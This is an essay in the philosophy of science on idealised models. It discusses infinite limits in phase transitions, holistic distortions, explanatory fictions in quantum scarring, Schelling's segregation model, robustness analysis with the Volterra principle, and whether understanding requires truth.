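Physicists define a phase transition as a point where some quantity, or its rate of change, jumps or becomes infinite. In the Ising model, they calculate such quantities from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of the spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so a sum of finitely many terms does too, and a true jump is possible only with infinitely many spins. Kadanoff, whom Norton quotes, concluded that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". Yet the water in a kettle boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules.

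Renormalisation also seems to require an infinite system. A cubic crystal of 10²³ atoms has about 46 million atoms along each edge, so if a physicist doubles the width of the blocks at each step, they are about as wide as the crystal after 25 steps. According to Batterman, only an infinite system at its critical point can reach the fixed point, so the infinite idealisation is necessary for finding it. The result also explains the behaviour of large finite systems, which start out close to critical ones.

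If this is right, physicists cannot explain a fact about real matter without a false assumption about it. Some philosophers conclude that the theory of atoms and molecules cannot by itself explain phase transitions. Batterman claims only that the molecular theory does not adequately explain them, and does not deny that fluids consist of molecules. Margaret Morrison draws the stronger conclusion that phase transitions show something about the world that the molecular theory leaves out.

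### Limits of properties and limits of systems

Norton thinks that this argument confuses an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real system, with an idealisation, which in Norton's usage is a second, fictional system. When physicists let the number of particles go to infinity, they may only be asking what value some property approaches in larger and larger finite systems. Or they may be describing a system that really has infinitely many particles. The two can come apart, as Norton shows by stretching a sphere of radius 1 in various ways and comparing its surface area with its volume:

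- **Capsule.** If one inserts a longer and longer cylinder between the two halves of the sphere, the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule.
- **Ellipsoid.** If one stretches the whole sphere in one direction, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape again approaches an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, so it is a poor guide to long ellipsoids.
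- **Larger sphere.** If the sphere grows evenly to radius r, the ratio is 3/r, which approaches 0. There is no infinite sphere for this to be the ratio of, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre.

Infinite collections of particles can cause worse problems than the ellipsoid. In an endless row of masses joined by springs, all at rest, the equations of motion allow the masses to start moving spontaneously. Each mass gets its push from the next one along, and there is no last mass whose motion would need explaining. Such a row violates the conservation of energy, which every finite row obeys. Mathematicians can rule out these solutions by adding conditions, but they choose the conditions to make the infinite system behave like finite ones.

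Norton argues that renormalisation uses only the limits of properties. At each step, the old and new descriptions must give the same total free energy (the energy available to do work). In an infinite system this total is normally infinite, so the requirement would be as empty as the formula for infinitely many bacteria. Each step therefore applies to a finite system, and the fixed point, which Norton calls one of the "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties", marks what the steps approach.

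As for the jump, smooth functions can come as close to one as anyone likes. Norton's illustration is a well whose height at a distance x from its centre is (x/L)^(2n), where L is half its width and n is a whole number:

| n | Height at x = 0.9L | Height at x = 1.1L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.0000000007 | 190,000,000 |

For every n the curve is smooth, but for large n it is practically a box with vertical walls. Similarly, a quantity in a kettle of water can change so steeply that no instrument could distinguish the change from a jump. Fisher noted that experiments on very small samples do show a rounded change rather than a jump. Norton adds that finding a true discontinuity in ordinary matter would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

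Many other philosophers agree that a large finite system is enough. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) lists Craig Callender, Jeremy Butterfield, Tarun Menon, Patricia Palacios and Jingyi Wu as having argued this against Batterman. Menon and Callender accept that physicists have to study infinite systems to find the fixed points. But they deny that this requires treating any real sample as infinite, since physicists also have a theory of how finite samples behave differently from infinite ones.

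Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, accept Norton's distinction but find the reply incomplete. Norton treats the explanation of universality as a deduction from the laws of statistical mechanics, following Hempel. But Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, and it is unclear in what sense "this gas has infinitely many molecules" is even approximately true. Saatsi and Reutlinger assume for the sake of argument that physicists cannot do without the fixed points. They argue that an explanation of universality works by showing what the large-scale behaviour depends on. In their view, physicists need the fixed points as instruments for working this out, and using them this way does not commit anyone to the existence of infinite systems.

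The infinite limit is easy to do without in the Ising chain. A finite chain never reaches K = 0. Starting from K = 1, five removals leave a coupling of about 0.00016, and a longer chain allows more removals and a smaller coupling. "K goes to 0" is shorthand for this fact about finite chains. Physicists have no such simple formula in three dimensions, so they estimate the effect of a sample's size from approximate theory, simulations and experiments on small samples. These estimates are a form of de-idealisation, and they are possible because a single number, the size of the system, connects the finite cases to the infinite one. Rice has since argued that many idealised models distort their targets as wholes and have no such number to adjust.

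## Models whose false parts cannot be removed

Strevens and many other philosophers divide an idealised model into an accurate part, which explains, and an inaccurate part, which does no harm. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models do not come apart like this. According to Rice, the usual view makes three assumptions:

1. The target divides into features that matter to the outcome and features that do not.
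2. The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and one can tell what each contributes.
3. The accurate parts match the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

Rice finds these assumptions in Weisberg's account of minimalist idealisation, Elgin and Sober's account of harmless idealisations, and a common defence of scientific realism, on which we should believe only the parts of a theory that account for its success. Rice finds a weaker version of them even in Potochnik's view, because Potochnik has required explanations to include every cause that significantly influences the outcome.

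Rice sets aside the first assumption, which is about the world rather than about models, and argues against the other two. Rice argues that models often don't divide neatly enough for scientists to take out a false assumption and keep using the accurate parts, because they need the false assumption to apply the mathematics. Rice calls such models holistic distortions, meaning that they misrepresent their targets throughout, including the difference-makers.

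### The Hardy–Weinberg model

One of Rice's cases is a basic model in genetics. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A₁ and A₂, which make up shares p and q of all the copies in a population, so that p + q = 1. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent. If people mate at random, a child's two copies are like two independent draws from the whole pool, so the shares of children with each combination are

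A₁A₁: p², A₁A₂: 2pq, A₂A₂: q².

Among these children, A₁ has a share of p² + pq = p(p + q) = p, the same as before, so nothing changes in any later generation. The model explains why inheritance alone does not make a rare version of a gene disappear. It also shows how the number of people with two copies depends on how common the version is. If 13 per cent of copies are the sickle-cell version, about 1.7 per cent of children have two and 23 per cent have one. If the version were half as common, a quarter as many children would have two.

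The model assumes an infinite population with random mating, generations that do not overlap, and no mutation, migration or selection. Rice points out that most of these factors affect how real populations evolve, so the false assumptions also distort relevant features. Without an infinite population and random mating, the shares would not stay constant, so Rice thinks that removing these assumptions would leave no accurate part that could provide the explanation.

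Rice developed this view in a book, *Leveraging Distortions*, and answers four commentators in a reply with the same title (Rice 2022). One of them, Jay Odenbaugh, objected that biologists can make the Hardy–Weinberg model more realistic by adding selection or a finite population. Rice answers that this destroys the equilibrium biologists wanted to use, and that the added description of selection will itself be highly idealised.

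Odenbaugh's argument seems to me the stronger one. Suppose the sickle-cell gene affects only who survives to have children. Selection then changes the proportions among adults, but if the survivors mate at random, their children are again born in the proportions p², 2pq and q². The formula still holds in the more realistic model, as an accurate part should.

Geneticists can also calculate the effect of a finite population. Without selection or mutation, the share of people with one copy of each version of the gene falls on average by a fraction 1/(2N) in each generation, where N is the number of people. This share takes about 280 generations to halve in a village of 200, and about 1.4 million in a population of a million. A large population is therefore enough for near-stability, although Rice is right that exact stability requires an infinite one. The corrected model is still idealised,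 but this does not matter, for the reason Luo and Chua give.

Rice makes a similar argument about gases. Physicists derive the ideal gas law using the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how common each molecular speed is, and Rice holds that it applies only if molecules do not interact. In classical physics, that condition is unnecessary. The probability of a state of a gas in equilibrium is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is its total energy. E is the sum of a part that depends on the molecules' speeds and a part that depends on their positions, so the exponential splits into two factors. The forces between molecules affect only the factor for positions, so the speeds have the same distribution whether or not the molecules interact.

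Rice's argument is more convincing about optimality models such as the model of diving eiders. To find the strategy that selection favours, biologists treat the events in the lives of individual animals as statistically independent, which lets them use theorems about averages. The strategies they choose to compare may also not be the ones that competed in the past. Without a more accurate model of the birds' evolution, nobody can yet separate the eider model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, though this does not show that it has no accurate parts.

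### What Rice puts in place of accurate parts

According to Rice, a model can explain an outcome by correctly showing what the outcome depends on, even if the reasons for that dependence are different in the model and in the world. The eider model, for example, shows how the best times to dive depend on the tides and on how fast the birds digest mussels. The model could be right about this even though no real population has evolved in the way it describes.

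Scientists then need a reason to trust the model about these dependences. Rice suggests that one good reason is that the model and the target belong to the same universality class. The term comes from the physics of critical points, but Rice uses it for any group of real or imaginary systems that share the pattern a scientist is interested in. The group can be as small as one model and one target, and scientists don't need to know why its members behave alike.

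Rice's example is the ponds that form on melting Arctic sea ice. Hohenegger and colleagues (2012) compared the perimeters and areas of many ponds. In small ponds, the perimeter is proportional to the square root of the area, as in circles, so a pond with four times the area has twice the perimeter. Above about 100 square metres, ponds join up into winding shapes, and the perimeter becomes roughly proportional to the area itself. This change resembles phase transitions in other materials. It gave the researchers grounds for using homogenisation, a technique that replaces the patchwork of ice and water with an imaginary uniform material that behaves the same way on a large scale.

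The measurements are good evidence that the ponds share a pattern with other systems. But on Rice's broad definition, saying that a model and its target are in the same universality class means only that they share the pattern. It gives no further reason to expect the model to be right about cases nobody has measured. Renormalisation gives such a reason for magnets and fluids by showing why their differences do not matter.

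Another commentator, the philosopher Jennifer Jhun, asked how to tell universality classes apart. For example, one model might predict lifetime income from years of education, while another also includes parents' education. Rice answers that if parents' education hardly affects the pattern of interest, both models probably belong to the same class as the real population, but if it has a significant effect, only the second does. In this example, a model has to include the factors that make a difference, which is close to what Strevens and Weisberg say.

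Catherine Elgin suggests that a model's distortions are acceptable if they do not affect difference-makers. Rice replies that models distort difference-makers as well, and that looking at different aspects of the target does not always avoid the problem. Physicists, for example, have several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another about the same features. Pincock asks how much an explanation must include about irrelevant factors. Economists can explain why a monopoly charges more than competing firms without mentioning how rich its customers are. Rice answers that if someone raises the matter, the explanation should show *that* customers' income is irrelevant, but it need not show *why* unless the question is about universality.

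Rice also agrees with veritists that what scientists understand consists of truths. Scientists can accept information from a model about how one thing depends on another without accepting the model itself. Rice's view is therefore less radical than it first appears, because Rice denies that a model needs accurate parts but still requires scientists to get accurate information from it.

### Orbits that no particle follows

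The philosopher Alisa Bokulich defends explanations that seem even harder to reconcile with veritism, because what scientists cite to explain the phenomenon does not exist. *Do fictions explain?* (Nguyen 2020) describes Bokulich's distinction between models that distort something real and fictions, which add a kind of thing that the target does not contain. For example, oceanographers explain why tides are larger at new and full moon by saying that the gravitational forces of the Sun and the Moon line up. According to general relativity, there are no such forces, only curved spacetime.

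Bokulich's main example comes from quantum mechanics. It uses an imaginary ball that moves without friction on a table shaped like a stadium, with two straight sides and a semicircle at each end. Almost any shot sends the ball along a chaotic path that eventually covers the whole table evenly. A few special shots make it repeat the same path endlessly, such as a rectangle or a bow tie. Most of these periodic orbits are unstable, so the slightest nudge sends the ball off on a chaotic path.

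An electron can also be confined in a stadium-shaped enclosure. Quantum mechanics describes it by a wavefunction, which gives the probability of finding it in each place. In many of its high-energy states, the electron is much more likely to be found along one of the ball's periodic orbits than elsewhere. Physicists call this scarring. It might not be expected, since a ball does not linger near an unstable orbit in the long run. Physicists still define scarring by reference to the ball's orbits, as *Antiscarring in Chaotic Quantum Wells* (2024) does, although no electron follows one. That would require an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, which quantum mechanics rules out.

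Physicists nevertheless use the orbits to explain the scars. They imagine launching a small bundle of waves, or wavepacket, along a periodic orbit. The packet spreads as it travels, but part of it returns and overlaps with the original packet. The more unstable the orbit, the smaller the overlap. In the simplest approximation, where 1 would be a perfect match, the overlap after one trip is about 0.8 if neighbouring paths get 2.7 times further apart on each trip round, and about 0.3 if they get 20 times further apart. Less unstable orbits therefore leave stronger scars.

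The returning waves reinforce the original ones only if they are in step, which happens at certain energies. Apart from a fixed correction for bouncing off the walls, the orbit's length must be a whole number of wavelengths. Suppose the stadium is 4 units long, so the orbit running back and forth along its middle is 8 units long. Lengthening the straight sides by 0.04 units makes this orbit, and the wavelengths that fit it, 1 per cent longer. An electron's energy is inversely proportional to the square of its wavelength, so this orbit's scars appear at energies about 2 per cent lower.

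Physicists can therefore use the classical orbits to predict where scars will appear, how strong they will be and how they will change with the shape of the enclosure. They use the same method for quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons. As the voltage changes, a dot's conductance goes through a series of peaks, and the orbits that pass near its contacts help predict how the heights of the peaks vary.

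Bokulich has three main requirements for such explanations. They must refer to a model, the model must correctly show how the outcome depends on other things, and scientists must have a justification for applying the model to the case. For scarring, the justification is a theory by the physicist Martin Gutzwiller that relates quantum energies to classical periodic orbits.

Physicists can also find the scars without mentioning orbits, by using a computer to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a wave confined to the stadium. Bokulich accepts that this predicts the scars but thinks it gives "little physical insight". The calculation shows bow ties in some of the states but not why they are there, and physicists would have to repeat it for a stadium of a different shape. Bokulich therefore argues that the classical account answers more what-if questions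 and is the deeper explanation.

### Does the quantum account leave anything out?

Sullivan and Khalifa reply that Bokulich names no what-if question that only the classical account can answer. A computer can solve the equation for one stadium and then for a slightly longer one, and comparing the results shows what difference the length makes. They also complain that Bokulich does not explain what physical insight is, except as another word for understanding.

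King (2016), in *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations*, argues that the quantum account answers at least as many questions as the classical one, because the classical account is an approximation that sometimes fails. The physics supports this: according to Physics Today's *The paradoxical phenomenon of quantum scarring*, a wavepacket eventually spreads over the whole range of possible motions, and physicists can then no longer predict its behaviour from the orbit alone. The orbit gives the energy ranges in which to look for scars, but finding the exact states requires the full quantum calculation.

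King also doubts that answering what-if questions is enough to make a fiction explanatory. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets move on circles upon circles around the Earth, answers many questions about where planets will appear in the sky, but it does not explain their motion. In *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions* (2012), Bokulich responds to this objection by requiring a way to translate claims about the fiction into claims about what is really there. Gutzwiller's theory provides such a translation for the orbits, but nothing comparable exists for Ptolemy's circles.

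This is a good answer to the problem of Ptolemy, but it makes the fiction depend on the quantum account. Sullivan and Khalifa take a purely quantum treatment by Georgeot and Prange (1995) to show that wavepackets launched away from the orbits make no difference to scarring. They hold that the orbits explain the scars only because the orbits approximate this more accurate account. Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a similar tension between Bokulich's claim that fictions explain independently and her claim that they need a justification.

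Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that explanations are representations that people make, since a rock cannot be a good or bad explanation, and that a representation can use a fiction to convey truths. She traces much of the resistance to explanatory fictions to the idea that an explanation is the thing in the world that produced the event. On that view, an orbit that does not exist cannot explain anything, because it cannot produce anything. Bokulich's argument removes this objection, but leaves open whether the fictional part contributes to the explanation.

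Nguyen separates two questions. The first is why the scars are where they are. Physicists can answer that the scars' position depends on the shape of the enclosure. This answer contains no fiction, because the model correctly represents the shape, the scars and the connection between them. The second question is why the scars depend on the shape. The answer "because electrons follow classical orbits" is false, and physicists can answer correctly only by reinterpreting the orbits as something real. The wavepacket account suggests treating them as paths along which waves return and reinforce themselves. On this reading, the bow tie is a real path in the enclosure, and the only fiction is that a particle travels along it.

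So Bokulich seems right that an explanation of scarring should mention the orbits, and Sullivan and Khalifa seem right that it need not say anything false about them. Sullivan and Khalifa also claim that the orbits only make calculation easier and the important features more noticeable, which is less convincing. A physicist could have the computer's results for a thousand stadiums and never notice that a 1 per cent longer orbit lowers the energies of its scars by 2 per cent. Someone who notices this has learned another truth about scars, as well as a quicker way to calculate them.

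## Toy models and agreement between different models

Physicists who explain scars by classical orbits can use quantum mechanics to work out when the orbits are reliable. Many models in biology and the social sciences have no such theory to check them against, and are also extremely simple. Philosophers call very simple, heavily idealised models toy models. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated.

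### Schelling's board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what happens when people choose where to live partly by who their neighbours are. The model has two kinds of household, X and O, on a board with some empty squares. A household has up to eight neighbours, which are the households in the squares around it. In one common version, a household stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that would be true, with distance counted in steps up, down and sideways.

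For a mixed start, we can fill a six-by-six board from the first 36 digits of π, with an X for 1, 3, 5 or 7, an O for 2, 4, 6 or 8, and an empty square for 9 or 0. We then go through the board row by row and move each dissatisfied household:

```
Start            After seven moves
X X O X X .      X X X X X .
O O X X X O      O O X X X X
. X . X O X      O . O X O X
O O O O O O      O O O O O O
X X O X O X      X X O . O .
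. X . O O O      . X X O O O
```

At the start, 8 of the 31 households are dissatisfied, and on average 47 per cent of a household's neighbours are like it. After seven moves everyone is satisfied and the average is 68 per cent, although no household needed more than 30 per cent to be satisfied. Every household started with some neighbours of the other kind, but six now have none.

Households separate because they leave places where their own kind is rare and settle where it is more common, which makes both places less mixed. Households with stricter preferences separate further. Hayes (2013) reports that when households object only to being in the minority, they end up with about 80 per cent of their neighbours like themselves.

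The rule does not make segregation inevitable. If the two groups filled the board in a chessboard pattern, between a third and a half of each household's neighbours would belong to its own group, and nobody would move. But such patterns are rare among random arrangements, and households that look only at their own neighbours are unlikely to produce one.

### What the board shows about cities

Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which is an account of how something could come about, not necessarily how it did. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks that many people used to believe that segregation must result from explicitly racist preferences. The model is a counterexample to that belief, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what must be so, even if it doesn't resemble any actual city. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a map of a segregated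 city that its residents wanted segregation.

The model cannot show that any city became segregated in this way. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor. He acknowledged that both might matter more than individual choices, but wrote that "even third place deserves attention". For much of the twentieth century, many American property deeds barred Black buyers, and lenders often refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook page, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Even if that is right, the model could help to explain why segregation outlasted the rules that created it. Schelling similarly suggested that income differences could start the separation and preferences could then maintain it.

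### Checking the model against surveys

In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) replaced Schelling's threshold rule with preferences taken from surveys. Interviewers in Detroit had shown people drawings of neighbourhoods and asked which they would move into. In 1976, 16 per cent of white respondents said they would move into an area that was 57 per cent Black, and in 1992 about 28 per cent did. Attractiveness seemed to change gradually with the racial mix. When Bruch and Mare simulated a city of 250,000 homes with gradual preferences, most of the segregation disappeared, and they concluded that Schelling's result depended on the threshold.

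This conclusion came from a programming error. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, had different programmers write the model twice in different languages, and got high segregation both times. They also explained when gradual preferences lead to segregation, using a simplified case with two neighbourhoods and two groups of equal size. Let m be the share of one group that lives in the first neighbourhood, and let the other group be its mirror image. If people prefer neighbours like themselves, m settles where

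m = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m))),

where β measures how strongly preferences outweigh chance. If β is 2 or less, the only solution is m = 1/2, which is full integration. If β is 3, an even split is unstable, and the groups separate until 93 per cent of each lives in its own neighbourhood. The integrated results that Bruch and Mare published used a β of 1, at which people choose almost as if throwing darts at a map.

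Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, acknowledged the error and published corrected results, in which the preferences of Detroit's residents do produce high segregation. If everyone had the Black respondents' preferences, however, there would be very little segregation, with an index of dissimilarity of about 0.1. The index is 0 when every area has the same mix and 1 when no area is mixed.

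The two teams still disagreed about people who want to live in mixed areas. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that even a population that likes diversity can segregate. Bruch and Mare replied that this happened because the simulated people were fully satisfied only with an exact 50–50 split, which a single move can upset. At least 85 per cent of Black respondents in Detroit would accept a neighbourhood anywhere from 29 to 86 per cent white, so a few moves would not drive them out. This seems a good reply, though nobody knows how wide the acceptable range has to be to prevent segregation.

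*Modeling individual-level heterogeneity in racial residential segregation* changes another assumption by allowing white residents to differ in how tolerant they are. Its model predicts less segregation than one in which they are all equally tolerant. *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences* raises the possibility that surveys may also mislead, because people may overstate their taste for diversity to an interviewer.

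In *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods*, Davis, Gregory and Hartley (2025) avoided this problem by estimating preferences from where people in 197 American metropolitan areas actually moved. They found that many groups strongly prefer to live mostly or entirely among people of their own race. They then simulated an expansion of low-income housing that should have made neighbourhoods more mixed. Once people had moved in response, every simulated area was much more segregated than before. When the economists repeated the simulations with much weaker preferences, many areas became more integrated.

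These studies are good evidence that preferences help to keep American cities segregated, but they also make Schelling's model less relevant to those cities. The model's surprising result is that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, which is what anyone would expect if many people have strong ones.

### Explanatory without being an explanation

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that some models are explanatory without being explanations. A model is explanatory in their sense if it can justify true beliefs about a phenomenon and help people see how those beliefs bear on why it happens. An explanation must also accurately represent the relevant features of a real system.

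Besides Schelling's board, they discuss the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used in the 1970s to study why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Many biologists had thought that animals hold back for the good of the species. In the game, two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight until one is injured, at a cost C that is greater than V. Doves only threaten, and retreat if attacked. The average payoffs are:

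- a hawk meeting a hawk: (V − C)/2
- a hawk meeting a dove: V for the hawk and 0 for the dove
- a dove meeting a dove: V/2

Hawks and doves each do better than the other when they are rare. The two do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C. If V is 4 and C is 10, hawks settle at 40 per cent of the population, and if the animals meet at random, only 16 per cent of contests are fights between two hawks. So selection among individuals can produce restraint without any benefit to the species.

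Rohwer and Rice point out that no real population is infinite, pairs off at random, passes on its strategies unchanged and turns every victory directly into offspring. They call such assumptions hypothetical pattern idealisations and consider them a fourth kind, alongside Weisberg's three. Modellers would not want to remove these assumptions even with a better computer, because their simplicity lets one model apply to many species. Modellers also do not claim to have captured the main causes in any one species.

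Potochnik rejects the view that idealised models need a further step before they can explain. On Potochnik's account, Schelling's model explains the segregation of any city that embodies the model's pattern, however false the model's other assumptions are. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because someone would first have to show that the city embodies the pattern. Studies like that of Davis and colleagues are attempts to find out whether it does.

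In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann draw a related distinction between toy models that are embedded in an established theory and autonomous ones, which are not. A model in which one planet orbits the Sun and nothing else exists is embedded in Newton's theory, which justifies the model and lets astronomers calculate how much the other planets would change the orbit. An embedded model can therefore give understanding of how something actually happens. Schelling's board is autonomous, because no established theory of house-moving justifies it. Reutlinger and his colleagues think autonomous models often give understanding only of how something could happen.

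The Hawk–Dove game is harder to classify. Natural selection is part of a well-confirmed theory, but that theory does not give the payoffs for a particular species or show how much the game's false assumptions matter, so a biologist still has to study stags to find out why they hold back in fights.

### A theorem that is useful because it fails

Some models are informative because they do not fit the world. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under ideal conditions, a company's total value does not depend on how much of its money it borrows. The conditions include no taxes, no bankruptcy costs, and investors who know as much as managers and can borrow as cheaply as companies.

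Suppose two companies each earn £10 million a year for ever. The first has no debt, and its shares are worth £100 million. The second owes £40 million at 5 per cent interest, and its shares are worth £70 million, so shares and debt together come to £110 million. An investor with a tenth of the second company's shares receives a tenth of the £8 million left after interest, or £800,000 a year. The investor could instead:

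1. sell those shares for £7 million;
2. borrow £4 million at 5 per cent;
3. buy a tenth of the first company for £10 million.

The new shares would bring in £1 million a year, of which £200,000 would go on interest. The investor's income would still be £800,000, with £1 million in cash left over. Other investors would do the same until the difference in value disappeared.

Real companies care how much they borrow, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in a way that matters. Economists can look for it by relaxing the conditions one at a time. If companies pay 25 per cent tax on profits after interest, the second company saves £500,000 a year. At 5 per cent interest, this saving is worth £10 million, which would justify the higher value. But tax alone would lead companies to borrow as much as they could. Most don't, so economists also have to consider the costs of debt, such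 as the risk of bankruptcy.

The philosopher Frank Hindriks calls this method "explanation by relaxation". Strevens's account doesn't fit it well, because assuming zero tax here does not mean that tax makes no difference. The theorem serves as a baseline, like a frictionless plane, and the departure from it explains companies' behaviour. This works only if the theorem's other steps are right, which economists can check in the proof.

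### The Volterra principle

Most toy models come with no such proof about the world, so scientists need another way to find out whether a result depends on a false assumption. They can change the assumption and check whether the result still holds. A result that holds under many such changes is called robust. For example, Rohwer and Rice note that Schelling's result holds for many neighbourhood sizes, preferences and rules for moving.

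The biologist Richard Levins recommended this method in 1966. He thought that no model of a population could be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should treat one problem with several models that simplify it differently. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In Weisberg's later, more detailed account, scientists look for a result that several models share, identify the structure that produces it, and test when the result breaks down. They end up with a conditional claim that, other things being equal, anything with that structure will behave that way.

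Weisberg's main example is the Volterra principle. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic fell sharply. Sharks, rays and similar predators rose from 12 per cent of the catch at the port of Fiume in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918, and fell back after the war. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations for the numbers of prey, N, and predators, P:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

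dP/dt = abNP − mP.

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a measures how often predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Dividing the second equation by P shows that the predators' growth rate per head is abN − m. Over a full cycle the predators return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of prey is m/(ab). By the same reasoning, the average number of predators is r/a.

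Fishing that kills both species at a rate h lowers r to r − h and raises m to m + h. As long as h is less than r, the average number of prey rises to (m + h)/ab, and the average number of predators falls to (r − h)/a. Fishing slows the prey's growth, but their average number rises because fishing also kills their predators.

Suppose r is 1 per year, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The first row of this table gives the averages for Volterra's equations, and the others give the levels at which the populations settle when one assumption is changed:

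| Model | Prey: no fishing | Prey: h = 0.1 | Predators: no fishing | Predators: h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 500 | 600 | 100 | 90 |
| Prey have limited food | 500 | 600 | 75 | 60 |
| Predators fight each other a little | 1,000 | 1,050 | 100 | 90 |
| Predators fight each other a lot | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 | 90 |

In the second row, the food supply could support at most 2,000 prey. In the last two, fighting adds cP to the predators' death rate, where c is 0.005 or 0.02. The principle holds with limited food and with mild fighting, but fails in the last row, where fishing makes both species rarer. Fishing leaves fewer predators, so each is less likely to die in a fight, and the predators can maintain their numbers on less prey. In these equations, fishing reduces the prey whenever c is greater than a. A weaker version of the principle, that fishing raises the number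 of prey per predator, holds in every row. This version is also closer to the Fiume records, which give shares of a catch and not numbers of fish in the sea.

### When models share their mistakes

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that scientists never vary all of a model's false assumptions. The four models in the table all assume, for example, that the predators eat nothing else and that fishing kills both species at the same rate, so their agreement cannot show whether these assumptions matter. Potochnik writes that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that until scientists have removed every idealisation, only their background knowledge gives them reason to think that a model describes a cause.

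The objection is right about agreement on its own. If scientists had tried only the first three models, the principle would have looked safer than it is. But requiring them to remove every idealisation is too strict because, as Luo and Chua argue, nobody has a full description of anything. Robustness shows which assumptions a result does not depend on, and scientists can then test the remaining ones by observation. The catches at Fiume are evidence of this kind, but they are only one case, and other things also changed during the war.

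Shared mistakes matter most when people treat agreement as evidence for a prediction. Suppose that each of ten climate models has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a particular prediction. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If any error would come from a treatment of clouds that they all share, the chance is still 20 per cent. Real climate models fall between these two cases, because modelling groups borrow code and ideas from one another.

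The projections from a group of models, called an ensemble, can span a narrower range than the real uncertainty, because scientists do not choose the models to cover every possibility. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) explains that each modelling centre tunes its model to give the most accurate projections it can, and that any centre may contribute if it meets the technical standards. The paper adopts the philosopher Wendy Parker's description of an ensemble as "a collection of best guesses".

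Walmsley, who criticised Weisberg's account of ensembles, also argues that building several models should not count as a kind of idealisation. This seems right, since running a second model does not make the first model's assumptions any more or less false. To learn whether a shared assumption matters, climate scientists need a model without it, or measurements that do not depend on it.

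## Whether understanding requires truth

Suppose a physicist has checked that the ideal gas law is accurate to within one per cent for the gas in a tank. The derivation of the law still assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another. Philosophers who agree about the physics disagree about whether this assumption is part of what the physicist understands. Veritists, or factivists, say that it is only a means of reaching understanding, while non-factivists say that it can be part of the understanding.

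### Paint samples and felicitous falsehoods

Catherine Elgin's case against veritism relies on a comparison with paint samples. A sample card in a paint shop has a size, a weight and a colour, but customers use it only to learn about the colour. In Elgin's terms, the card exemplifies the colour, which means it both has the colour and refers to it. Exemplification is selective, and the card does not exemplify its size or weight. Elgin thinks models work in the same way. A model exemplifies some features that it shares with its target, and people who know how to use the model ignore its other features.

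One of Elgin's examples is the usual diagram of the Earth's orbit, a long ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The real orbit is so nearly circular that an accurate drawing 10 centimetres long would be only about 0.014 millimetres narrower than it was long. That is much less than the thickness of a pencil line, so the drawing would look like a circle. The usual diagram exaggerates the shape so that people can see it is an ellipse, and it misleads only those who try to measure the proportions.

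Elgin calls idealised models "felicitous falsehoods" because their inaccuracy makes them useful. Scientists can accept a claim that is "true enough", or close enough to the truth for their purpose, without believing it. Accepting it means using it as a premise in a certain kind of reasoning while knowing that it is false.

Elgin thinks that scientists need not always use the most accurate model they have, because irrelevant detail gets in the way of understanding, as it does in conversation. She cites the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not give more information than the purpose requires. Listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. For example, just before a drop of water breaks off from a tap, physicists can treat the water as a thin vertical line and ignore gravity. They then find that drops of different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point.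 According to Elgin, someone who calculated every detail of every drop would not learn from the calculations that gravity is irrelevant there, or that the liquids have a shape in common.

Potochnik attributes the need for idealisation partly to the limits of human minds. Elgin instead compares models to telescopes, which extend what people can see, rather than to spectacles, which only correct a defect. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin writes that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in moving fluids. But such a God would already know that all the drops have the same shape and that gravity hardly affects it, and both are truths. The example supports the view that patterns are worth knowing about, but not that knowing them requires a falsehood.

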